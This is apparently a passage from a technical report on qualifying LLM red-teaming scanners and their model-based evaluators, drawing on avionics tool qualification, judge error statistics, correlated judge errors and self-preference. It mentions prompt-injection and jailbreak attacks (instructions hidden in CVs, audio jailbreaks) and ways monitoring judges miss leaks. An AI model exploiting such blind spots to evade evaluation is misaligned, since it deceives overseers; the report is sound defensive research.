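*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pass-or-fail test that fits a compliance claim well. The test assumes that the system is over the limit and passes it only if the reported rate would be very unlikely in that case. If exactly 5% of attempts succeeded, the evaluator with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.98 would report 4.9% on average. Subtracting a margin for the size of the scan and the labelled set gives a pass mark of 2.7%, so a reported rate of 4% fails.

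When the labelled set contains no false positives, their formula treats the specificity as exactly 1.00, with no uncertainty, which makes the margin too small. Lee and colleagues' interval guards against this by adding imaginary observations.

### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one no better than chance. If an evaluator flags 30% of successful attacks and 28% of failed ones, J is 0.02, so a change of one percentage point in the reported ASR moves the corrected rate by 50 points.

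*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how the correction can make a result worse. Language models graded answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so the shared error rates were badly wrong.

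This is a strong argument for labelling replies from the system under test, especially if a company wants to compare two versions of its assistant built on different models.

The correction also fails if the reported ASR is lower than the false-positive rate. With a specificity of 0.98, the false-positive rate is 2%, so a reported ASR of 1% gives a negative corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. This is mathematically reasonable, but a company shouldn't present that zero as evidence that no attacks succeeded. A negative result may also mean that the specificity is wrong for this scan.

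A correction for judge errors can look plausible but be unreliable if the labelled set is small. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) studied attacks hidden in sound recordings and corrected an attack success rate (ASR) of 77% to about 87% (roughly 83% to 95%). The judge had missed 13 of 99 successful attacks and wrongly flagged two of 21 failed ones, so its false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. This uncertainty matters less at such a high ASR because few attacks fail, but a false-positive rate estimated from 21 replies would be too imprecise for checking whether a system meets a 5% ASR limit.

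The error rates must use the same unit as the claim. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If the evaluator wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five failed attacks 9.6% of the time. A company that reports garak's hit@5 therefore can't correct that figure with error rates measured on single replies.

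Fiedler got steadier estimates from another method, PPI++. It starts with the success rate among the hand-labelled replies and adjusts it by the difference between the evaluator's reported rates in the scan and in the labelled set. But Lee and colleagues found that a simpler version of this method is biased when the labelled set and the scan have different true success rates. The recruitment company deliberately collected the leaks that make up a third of its labelled set, so to use PPI++ it would also need to label a random sample of the scan.

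### What a reported zero can support

The correction is least informative when the scanner reports nothing. If the specificity is also 1.00, the corrected rate is zero whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an LLM judge reported no defects but people confirmed 23. The paper concludes that putting an upper limit on the true rate after a reported zero requires human labels.

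With human labels, the company can support its claim that the true rate is below 5%. Zero successes in 600 independent attempts show, at 95% confidence, that the evaluator's reported rate is below 0.5%. Dividing by the evaluator's known sensitivity of 60% gives a true rate below 0.83%. Any sensitivity above 10% would be enough to support the claim.

The evaluator's miss rate must be below 5% because misses cluster by type of leak. Suppose the evaluator catches every phone number written in digits and none written in words, and 60% of the leaks in the labelled set are in digits. Its measured sensitivity is 0.60. If the real assistant leaks only in words, the sensitivity in the scan is zero, and any calculation that uses the measured figure fails. An evaluator that has caught 92 of 93 varied leaks is much less likely to miss a whole type of leak.

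### When reading a random sample is better

If people have to label hundreds of replies anyway, they could label a random sample from the scan and estimate the success rate from that. With 300 random, independent replies, the company could claim a rate below 5% if the readers found no more than eight leaks, without needing to know anything about the evaluator.

Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the evaluator's labels gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly. At a true rate of 5%, their formula implies that an evaluator with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 96% on both for the correction to be more precise. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

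For a single scan, the recruitment company should probably read the random sample. Qualification is more attractive if the company scans every release, because it can reuse the labelled set as long as the configuration and the style of the replies stay the same. The labelled set also shows which kinds of leak the evaluator misses, while a random sample from a safe system may contain no leaks.

### Why a qualified scanner can still have inadequate probes

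The labelled set tests how well the evaluator judges replies. It doesn't show whether the probes can provoke the replies the scanner is meant to catch. An evaluator could recognise every phone number leaked in a Polish reply and still report a clean result because no probe was in Polish.

A scanner's coverage can be very uneven across attack types. In the late-2024 versions that Brokman and colleagues tested, garak had 2,852 prompts for context and continuation attacks but 41 for gradient-based attacks, which use calculations on a model's internals to find text that defeats its restrictions. PyRIT had 20 multi-turn attacks. Even with a perfect evaluator, 20 independent failed attacks are consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%.

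A probe may also make too few attempts per request. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a 1% chance of success per independent attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400. A probe that makes five attempts would detect this weakness 5% of the time.

Brokman and colleagues judged the quality of attacks partly by success rates from each scanner's own evaluator, so false positives would make weak attacks look effective. The recruitment company can avoid this problem by running its probes on the weakened copy of the assistant and having people read the replies. If the probes can't extract data with the access control switched off, they are too weak to support a claim about the real system.

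Success on the weakened copy doesn't prove that the probes are adequate, so the company also needs a written argument that they are. The company can list the ways someone might try to get at applicants' data, note which probes cover each one, and count the distinct prompts. It should either add a test for any gap, such as instructions hidden in an uploaded CV, or state in the claim that the gap is excluded.

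### The qualification record

The record should let an assessor repeat the calculation and see why the company accepted each category. NASA has published avionics examples from a simulated DO-330 qualification of Kind 2, a tool that checks designs against formal requirements. Fiedler's reporting checklist covers the statistical part and includes advice to weaken a claim when the evaluator's error rates look bad.

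The entries below are invented, and use the better evaluator from the interval table:

| Item | Entry for the recruitment assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | Fewer than 5% of the listed attempts disclose another applicant's contact details. The clean or near-clean scan replaces human testing. |
| Tier and worst result of a miss | Tier 2. An applicant's employer learns that they are looking for another job. |
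| Requirements and limits | The written definition for each category. Miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, with one miss allowed in 93. No more than one false positive in 200. |
| Configuration | Scanner version, probes, evaluator, cut-off, length limit, response field, temperature and assistant build, with the configuration file attached. |
| Harness tests | Expected and actual results for all six targets. All matched. |
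| Seeded vulnerabilities | Ten planted records, with the access control switched off. The scanner reported leaks of all ten. |
| Labelled set | 93 leaks from the weakened copy and from testers, one per prompt. 200 failed attacks chosen at random from a scan of the real build. |
| Labellers | Two people, working separately. Kappa 0.91 for contact details and 0.38 for application status. A third person settled the disagreements. |
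| Evaluator's errors | One miss in 93 and no false positives in 200. Sensitivity 0.99, specificity 1.00, J 0.99, each with its confidence interval. |
| Scan result | 12 reported successes in 600 scored attempts, or 2%. No attempts without a score. |
| Correction | Rogan–Gladen formula, with error rates from this assistant only. Corrected rate 2.0%, 95% interval 0.3% to 3.4%, covering uncertainty from both the scan and the labels. |
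| Probe coverage | A table of attack routes with the number of distinct prompts for each. Instructions hidden in CVs are excluded from the claim. |
| Known problems | The scanner's open bug reports, and the text of the one leak that the evaluator missed. |
| Decision | Contact details accepted. Application status rejected because the labellers disagreed about the definition. Interview notes not tested, because the company collected only 17 leaks. |
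| Responsibility | Names of the people who ran the tests, labelled the replies and approved the decision, with dates and signatures. |
| Raw evidence | The full scan log, all the labelled replies, both sets of original labels and the script that calculated the results. |

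## Checking an evaluator that is itself a language model

Two people need about five hours between them to label the recruitment company's 300 replies, while a language model could do it in minutes. But if the company uses one language model's labels to test another, it also has to find out how often the labelling model is wrong. It could check that model with a third, but then it would need to know how often the third is wrong. In the March 2026 garak study, one researcher made the final check by labelling 200 replies to test the model that had checked the evaluators.

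### Where avionics ends the chain

Makers of avionics tools have the same problem because they use software to build and test their tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), an explanatory paper without official status, addresses it with a passage from DO-330. If a company is qualifying a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4, any other tool used to build or verify it also needs qualification, unless someone verifies the other tool's output. The other tool needs the same TQL as the tool being qualified if it could insert an error, or TQL-5 if it could only miss one.

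The rule doesn't apply to tools used to build or verify a TQL-5 tool. Suppose a vendor is qualifying a static analyser at TQL-4 and uses a test program to compare the analyser's output with the expected output. If nobody checks the comparisons, the test program needs to be qualified at TQL-5. Any tools the vendor uses to check the test program don't need to be qualified.

Pothon explains why tool qualification can stop at TQL-5. At that level, confidence depends mainly on whether the operational requirements are accurate and complete and whether the tests are representative, and less on the software that runs the tests.

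The exemption would be too broad if applied literally to LLM scanners. A Tier 1 scanner corresponds to TQL-5, so the company could check the scanner's evaluator with any unqualified model. In avionics, an engineer can usually work out the right answer before running the test, for example by counting the `goto` statements in a source file. But when a model labels the chatbot replies used to check an evaluator, its labels serve as the right answers. The proposed tiers should therefore exempt the script that counts the labels, but not a model that supplies them.

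### Human labels

A human-labelled sample ends the chain of language models checking one another because people can supply the right answers without a language model. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a reference is independent only if its errors are unrelated to those of the system under test. By that standard, a second language model's answer is "external but not independent". Known correct answers and the results of running a program can qualify.

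Human annotators also make mistakes, and they sometimes make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that human annotators were more independent of one another than language models were, but still much less independent than their number would suggest. The quality of human labels also depends on the definition annotators apply. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), people chose the better of two answers, and the two labellers the study retained agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

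Using a model as the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed, but often not by much. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. If the recruitment company needed 300 labels without a judge, it would still need at least 150 with such a judge. A judge much more capable than the assistant might save more.

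### Results that a simple program can confirm

A scanner's clean result gives an engineer nothing to check. Model checkers, which are programs that search for ways a design could break a requirement, have the same weakness. A model checker that finds a violation prints the steps so that an engineer can replay them, but one that finds no violation provides nothing to replay. *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers* (Mebsout and Tinelli, 2016) describes such tools as giving "no evidence when they say yes".

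Engineers can have a model checker write out a proof, called a proof certificate, whenever it concludes that a design is safe. A much simpler program then checks the proof. If it accepts the proof, a bug in the model checker can't have made that conclusion wrong, so the engineers have to trust only the simple program. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), from a project for NASA, investigates whether a company could qualify the certificate checker under DO-330 instead of the model checker. Every safe verdict needs its own certificate, though, which takes computing time to produce and check.

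Some scanner results allow a similar check:

| What the evaluator has to decide | Simple check | Can it confirm a finding? | Can it confirm a pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply contain a planted phone number? | Search the reply for the digits | Yes | Only that the number does not appear in digits |
| Did the assistant change another applicant's record? | Compare the test database before and after | Yes | Yes, for the records compared |
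| Did an agent read a planted file outside its folder? | Search the file-access log | Yes | Yes, if the log is complete |
| Does the reply paraphrase an interview note? | None | No | No |
| Is the advice in the reply harmful? | None | No | No |

Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists some tests that a short program can grade and others that it can't. One checks whether a coding agent reads "canaries", which are pieces of data planted outside the area where the agent may work. Another checks whether a model gives specialised advice that it isn't competent to give. A short program can search for a canary, but it can't determine whether a suggested dose of medicine is dangerous for the person who asked.

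The recruitment company could narrow its claim to one that a short script can check in full: "No reply contains any of the ten planted phone numbers in digits, ignoring spaces and punctuation." The company could test the script thoroughly in an afternoon, then run it on all 600 replies. The claim would no longer cover numbers written in words or hints such as "her number ends in 482". People or a validated evaluator would still have to check for those.

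The company can also have its language model quote the leaked number and name the applicant in every finding, so that a script can confirm that the number appears in the reply and belongs to that applicant in the database. This would remove findings based on invented numbers, but it wouldn't reveal leaks the model missed, because the model quotes nothing when it passes a reply.

### When regulators might accept two dissimilar tools

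If no simple check exists, a company may want to run two different evaluators and rely on their agreement. Pothon's analysis of dissimilar tools in avionics suggests that this rarely reduces the qualification work:

| Use | One tool | Two dissimilar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: a code generator | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | The generator needs no qualification, but a second generator and a comparison program together need TQL-5 |
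| Criterion 2, Levels A and B | TQL-4 | Both need TQL-5 |
| Criterion 2, Levels C and D | TQL-5 | At least one needs TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3, all levels | TQL-5 | At least one needs TQL-5 |

The code generator's row assumes that the company uses the comparison only to verify the source code, not to cut other tests. Pothon warns that even then, the requirements for the comparison may be harder to write than those for a qualified generator.

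He sees the greatest benefit under criterion 2 at Levels A and B, where the company would no longer need the vendor's development records. That would also help a company that uses a commercial scanner.

To get this benefit, the company must show that the tools are unlikely to make the same error on the same input. DO-330 suggests using separate development teams or different technical approaches. The company must also show that neither tool can alter the other's output. No standard specifies how far dissimilarity lowers the level, so Pothon advises companies to put their argument in the certification plan and show it to the authority early. He expects authorities to decide case by case, and concludes that the benefits are "generally very low".

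A text search and a language model use clearly different technical approaches. Two language models from different companies are built by separate teams but use broadly the same approach, and a customer can't inspect how much their training data overlaps.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of leaks, and the company counts a leak if either reports it. Together they miss 1% of leaks (10% of 10%) if their misses are independent, but they still miss 10% if they both miss the same leaks.

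For cases in between, let $m$ be each evaluator's miss rate and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always miss together. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly the errors of language-model judges correlate. The table applies some of their figures to two evaluators that each miss ten leaks in 100:

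| Pair of evaluators | Correlation | Leaks that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0 |
| One leading commercial model and one small open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| Two from a set of ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8 |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0 |
| Identical misses | 1 | 10.0 |

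If the correlation is above about 0.44, the two evaluators together would exceed the recruitment company's 5% limit for misses. This calculation is only an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues measured all errors in choosing the better of two replies, not missed leaks. The row with the small open-weight model is especially optimistic, because those models chose the better reply in only about two thirds of pairs and may not be able to achieve a 10% miss rate.

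Counting a leak when either evaluator reports it also adds false positives. If each wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks, the pair could wrongly flag up to 4%, so false positives alone could bring the measured ASR close to a 5% limit. Requiring both to report a leak would reduce false positives but raise the miss rate to between 10% and 20%.

The company can treat the pair as a single evaluator by running both on the same labelled leaks and applying the usual limit to the leaks that both miss. It then doesn't need to estimate the correlation.

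### How strongly model judges share errors

Hossain and colleagues express shared errors as an effective number of judges. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The main set of ten judges used five open-weight models, each with two prompt styles. With a correlation of 0.206 between judges, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

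Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of 400 general comparisons, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation between their errors rose to 0.60. A majority vote among the three was right on 68%, which was worse than their average.

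Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, since the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of Google's Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share.

Kohli found an even lower effective number on a different task, with nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The models, from seven families, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent votes.

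People also disagree about many of these items, and several of the models were older, so the percentages don't apply to a scan. But the result supports checking some replies on which every evaluator agrees, including unanimous passes, which a reviewer is least likely to check.

Using another type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, which are built to make such judgements, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The LLM judges also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study couldn't separate several possible causes, including shared training data and unclear conventions in the task.

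### Evaluators that share a model family with the target

An evaluator's errors can also correlate with those of the system it tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. The paper advises measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and tested model.

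A judge may also favour text from its own model family. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes judging the safety of a closely related model as a conflict of interest. Awuni and colleagues measured this preference in 9,312 comparisons between answers from four open-weight families. In each comparison, the judges divided one point of support between two answers. The Gemma judge gave Gemma's answers 54.3% of the support on average, while the other judges gave the same answers 45.9%. The preference appeared in all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

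The comparison has to use different judges' ratings of the same answers. Comparing a judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of other families made Qwen seem strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Familiarity may explain part of the remaining preference. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

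Other results are less consistent:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges of medical answers ranked their own model's answers higher than other judges did. It had no ratings from doctors, so some of those answers may have deserved the higher rank.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints instead of prose. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had produced it, and labelling it as another's lowered it.
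- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro used alone, which was also the least stable judge and agreed least with people.

*CAREBench* is the closest of these to an LLM scan, because its judges decide whether replies are acceptable. Self-preference may therefore cause misses in the recruitment company's scan. Choosing an evaluator from another model family and removing the target's name from the evaluator's input are simple precautions, but models from two families could still miss the same leak.

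### Reviewers that believe the tool

A company might ask a second model to review the scanner's passes and, to save time, show it the evaluator's label and explanation. Liu and Gao reported why this is risky in *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026). They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations on C and C++ functions, taken from pairs with one vulnerable and one repaired version. The models also saw notes from a program analyser, some of which the researchers had falsified.

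A false assurance was a note describing a safety check that didn't exist. For example, it might describe line 12 as testing for a negative number when that line only returned an error code. With false assurances, a model's detection rate for real vulnerabilities was up to 19 percentage points lower than with accurate notes on the same code. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with accurate notes and 64% with false assurances.

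False alarms, which were notes denying that a check existed, never significantly lowered accuracy. The same model correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because a false alarm led it to search for the check and find it. Some other models were not misled by assurances, partly because they flagged almost every function whatever the notes contained.

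Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The best instruction worked in the first experiment but not in the replication. Checking each note against the code in a separate call, then showing the model which notes were false, recovered 12 points for one model. The gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant.

Nobody in this study judged chatbot replies, so the figures don't measure what would happen in a scan review. But an evaluator's pass is the same kind of assurance. The company should hide the evaluator's label and explanation from a reviewing model, as it does from human labellers, and then compare the model's verdict with the evaluator's.

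### Errors in the code that runs the checks

Another October 2026 study found few errors by the checking models but many in the software around them. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them. Separate model sessions that hadn't seen the first session's reasoning or tests then wrote more tests. They planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests detected.

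The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults on average. The most thorough checks by the same model in a fresh session detected 95.4%, but when GPT-5.5 did those checks, they detected 85.1%. A model from a different provider is therefore not automatically a better checker. The study used only one model from each company, so it can't show whether the difference came from the company or from the models' abilities.

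A test can expect the wrong behaviour, which Sion and April call a false oracle. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the checkers' tests had this fault, and most of the faulty tests required behaviour that the specification left open. The raw results looked much worse because 7% to 11% of the tests failed on a correct program.

The researchers' own harness caused most of those failures. Some tests were parametrised, meaning that one test runs several times with different inputs. The harness ran these tests without inputs and recorded each resulting crash as a failed test. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had counted as invalid. The builder exposed the fault by rejecting the complaints about its program. In one run, it left its code unchanged and replied that the tests had received no arguments.

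This fault made correct programs look wrong, so the builder had a reason to object. If a scanner's harness records crashes as passes, the company gets the result it wanted and may never investigate. Sion and April recommend that a harness reject evidence it can't run instead of reporting a failure. For the recruitment company, a crashed attempt should count as neither a pass nor a finding, and runs against the targets with known behaviour should test whether the harness does this before any model judges a reply.

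### Who owns the scanner

An evaluator that is technically separate may still belong to someone with an interest in the result. Sion and April cite IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, which distinguishes three kinds of independence from the developer. Technical independence means that people other than the developer check the system, managerial independence means that they decide what to check, and financial independence means that the developer doesn't control their budget.

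These can overlap, as with Promptfoo. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose code repository now describes the company as part of OpenAI. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business AI agents, including reports to help customers meet compliance expectations. OpenAI also publishes instructions for moving tests from its own evaluation service to Promptfoo.

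The default settings use OpenAI's models as well. Promptfoo's configuration guide lists GPT-5 as the default model for writing attacks, and its *About the Grader* page lists GPT-5 as the default evaluator. However, Promptfoo's page on OpenAI models lists GPT-6 Sol for built-in grading, so the company should take the evaluator's name from its own run rather than from the documentation. If the recruitment assistant also runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would supply the model under test, the scanner, the attacks and the verdicts.

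OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo doesn't show that the tool's results are biased. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source and to support "a diverse range of providers and models". Because the tool is open source, outsiders can inspect its code and the evaluator's instructions. But neither the founders' statement nor OpenAI's announcement addresses whether a scanner should grade its owner's models.

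A user can choose a different evaluator, but one of the settings for doing so also changes the model that writes the attacks. For general tests, outside red teaming, Promptfoo picks a default evaluator based on which AI companies' credentials it finds on the user's system. A company with credentials only for its assistant's model provider could therefore get an evaluator from that provider without choosing it.

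Switching scanners may only replace one developer that has a stake in the results with another. Agent Security Index lists Nvidia's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and Tencent's A.I.G among the main open tools, and all three companies also develop AI models. It also lists Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich. A company that uses one of these still has to choose an evaluator and measure its misses.

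The recruitment company has the strongest interest in a clean result, and it controls the settings. Promptfoo's users can write grading guidance that overrides the default criteria, and they can change a reply from fail to pass after the scan. Both features are useful for correcting mistakes, but an engineer facing a release deadline could add a rule that phone numbers already published elsewhere don't count, and the ASR would fall without any change to the assistant. The company should have someone outside the release team approve the guidance before the scan, and should keep the original label next to every correction.

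## Keeping the qualification valid and choosing who grants it

The recruitment company's qualification record covers one scanner version, one list of probes, one evaluator model with its prompt, one configuration, and an assistant built on one model. If any of these changes, the evaluator's measured miss rate may no longer apply, even though the scanner has the same name and its reports look the same.

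An expiry date alone wouldn't ensure that a qualification is still valid. A qualification may stay valid for two years if nobody changes the scanner, but the supplier of a hosted evaluator (a model that runs on the supplier's servers) could replace that model the day after the company signs the record.

### How avionics treats a changed tool

DO-330 distinguishes three situations for a tool that a company has already qualified, according to Pothon:

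- **Nothing has changed.** A project can reuse the tool if the version, the operational requirements and the operating environment are the same, and if it needs the same TQL or a less demanding one.
- **The environment has changed**, for example because of a workstation upgrade. The company checks that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents its own, and reviews its own verification and validation. It can do this without the vendor.
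- **The tool has changed.** The company works out which tests it has to repeat.

The last two call for a tool change impact analysis. In the equivalent analysis the FAA describes for aircraft software, the company determines how far the change extends, what it affects, and what verification will show that the software still works as intended. For an older TQL-5 tool, the company then repeats the verification or requalifies the tool.

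The analysis saves work by limiting the retest to what the change could affect. For example, a redesigned report page can't alter the evaluator's labels, so the company can record that reason and skip retesting the evaluator on the labelled replies.

The line between tool and environment is less obvious with an LLM scanner, because a hosted evaluator runs on someone else's computers, much like a service in the environment. The evaluator assigns the labels, so the company should treat a new model as a change to the tool, even if no file on the company's own computers has changed.

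### Retest triggers

The table adapts the avionics analysis to the recruitment company's scanner. No standard prescribes these retests.

| Trigger | What may have changed | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new scanner release with the same probes and evaluator | How the harness sends, records or counts replies | Run the six targets with known behaviour, then the labelled set. Explain every label that differs. |
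| New probes | The form in which leaks appear | Label successful attacks from the new probes. Until then, report their results separately. |
| A changed evaluator prompt, rule or cut-off | Any label in the categories that use it | Run the full labelled set for those categories, plus new replies that nobody used when writing the change. |
| The supplier updates a hosted evaluator | Any label | Run the full labelled set before the next scan counts. |
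| A new target model with a different style of refusal | The replies that the evaluator has to judge | Collect and label replies from the new model. |
| A new login, length limit or response field | Which text reaches the evaluator | Run the six targets and the seeded records. |
| A broader claim, or less human testing | The credit that the company takes | Check the tier again, and qualify any new category from the start. |

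A new target model is the easiest trigger to mishandle. If the company reruns the evaluator on the old model's labelled replies, it will get nearly the same score as before, because the test includes nothing from the new model. The company needs new replies to find out whether the evaluator still judges correctly when the style changes, for example if the old assistant refused with "I'm sorry" and the new one opens every answer with a friendly summary of the applicant's question.

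Changes to a hosted evaluator are hard to notice. If the supplier offers a dated version of the model, the company should choose it and plan to requalify when the supplier withdraws it. Otherwise, the company can run the labelled set immediately before and after each scan that supports a claim. At the prices Erez and colleagues paid for LLM judging, having the evaluator label the record's 93 leaks and 200 failed attacks would cost less than a dollar.

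An LLM judge may change a few labels between runs even when nobody has updated it, so the company should run the set several times during the first qualification and record how many labels usually change. If two labels usually change but 15 change in a later run, the supplier has probably changed something.

The rerun won't catch every deterioration. If an update makes the evaluator miss an additional 3% of leaks, and the misses are independent, a set of 93 leaks has a 94% chance of including at least one new miss. If the evaluator misses only an additional 1%, the chance falls to 61%.

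Suppose a rerun shows five misses instead of one, and all the new ones are phone numbers written in words. The evaluator no longer meets the limit of one miss in 93, so every clean result since the last good rerun is in doubt. That is a week of scans if the company last ran the set a week earlier, but it could be most of a year's scans if the company checks yearly. If the company kept the full logs, it doesn't have to repeat the attacks, because a qualified evaluator can relabel the stored replies.

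An engineer will then want to repair the evaluator's prompt, and may try many versions on the same 93 leaks until one passes. If 20 versions each had a true miss rate of 5%, and their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. The real chance would be lower because versions tested on the same replies aren't independent. The temptation to keep retrying is the reason to hold some labelled replies in reserve.

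### How often garak changes

garak's release history gives an idea of how often these triggers occur. Version 0.12.0 appeared on 1 July 2025, according to the release notes that SourceForge (2025) mirrors, and AppSec Santa dates version 0.14.0 to February 2026. By early December 2026, garak was at 0.18.0. That is six numbered steps in 17 months, or about one every three months, without counting smaller releases such as 0.13.2. Earlier releases came at least as often. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted 21 version tags by about May 2025, two years after the project's repository was created.

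Many of the changes are harmless for this purpose. Version 0.12.0 added progress indicators for translation tasks, which don't affect a label. But it also added audio probes and reworked the code of the Leak Replay probes. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, another release added an LLM judge and a new kind of hidden instruction, and separated the attack texts from the probes that send them. Safety CLI also records that an older release changed where a group of toxicity probes gets its lists.

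Small changes to evaluators are harder to spot in a list of titles. Ecosyste.ms' *NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests* includes a proposal called "update refusal prompt" and another that would give detectors a new way to match text. Either could change results for a user who relies on the component, but a compliance officer would see no cause for concern in either title.

The company can avoid most of this by staying on the version it qualified. If the evaluator is rule-based, or is an open model that the company runs itself, the labels then can't change without the company's knowledge. However, the scanner's probes get older every month.

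### When attacks change faster than qualification

People invent new jailbreaks every week, and labelling 300 replies alone takes two people several hours. A sceptical security engineer could conclude that a qualified scanner will always be outdated and that the effort would be better used on new attacks.

The engineer is right about probes, but evaluators go out of date more slowly. A reply that discloses a phone number usually looks much the same whether the attack used a fake recruiter or an instruction hidden in a CV. So the company can qualify the evaluator for each category of failure rather than each attack, and have its pipeline rerun the labelled set automatically. It can then add new probes as soon as they appear and list their results separately until it has tested the evaluator on the replies to them.

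The company can confirm and fix any leak that an untested probe finds, but it can't count the probe's passes as evidence yet. A report might therefore read: "Qualified probes: 12 reported successes in 600 attempts. New probes: 2 confirmed leaks in 80 attempts, passes not validated."

This answers the objection only as long as new attacks produce familiar kinds of replies, and not, for example, phone numbers spelled backwards or spread over five messages. Someone has to check whether the replies from each new probe are familiar, focusing on those the scanner marked as passes.

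Adaptive probes, which garak now combines with fixed ones, also make this difficult because they write each prompt after seeing the last reply, leaving no fixed list of prompts to record. The company can freeze the model that writes the attacks and its instructions, but if a supplier hosts that model, an update could weaken the attacks and lower the ASR while the evaluator's test results stay perfect. Running the probe on the weakened copy of the assistant before each scan would reveal a large drop in the attacks' strength.

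The delay also remains. After an attack becomes public, the company has no validated clean result for it until it has labelled enough replies, and attackers can already use the attack during that time. Retesting also doesn't help with attacks that nobody has published.

### User, vendor, laboratory or public body

| Who does the work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Has the real assistant, its settings and its replies | Wants a clean result, and may lack the statistics |
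| The vendor, through a qualification kit | Does the common work once for all customers | Can't test a customer's own system |
| An accredited laboratory | Has no stake in the product's release date | Costs money each time, and may know the application less well |
| A public body | Can keep its test cases secret and compare all scanners | Moves slowly, and can't test every use |

Aircraft makers already divide qualification work between vendor and user. According to MathWorks' *Tool Qualification*, the company's kit for its avionics tools contains plans, operational requirements, test cases and procedures. Customers license the kit separately from the tools and can use it on any number of projects. MathWorks automated the tests so that customers can easily run them on their own installations. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says users must still establish whether their environment suits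 the package.

According to Pothon, DO-330 suggests packaging the evidence that depends on the user separately from the rest, because each project needs its own qualification.

That division would work for an LLM scanner too. The vendor's part of the kit could contain definitions of success, targets with known behaviour, several hundred labelled replies from different models, and a script that calculates the error rates. If an evaluator fails on those replies, the customer can reject it within an hour. If it passes, the customer still needs labelled leaks from its own assistant, because error rates vary between systems. The kit therefore saves the customer much of the preparation, but little of the labelling that a Tier 2 claim depends on.

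### How the payment card industry approves scanners

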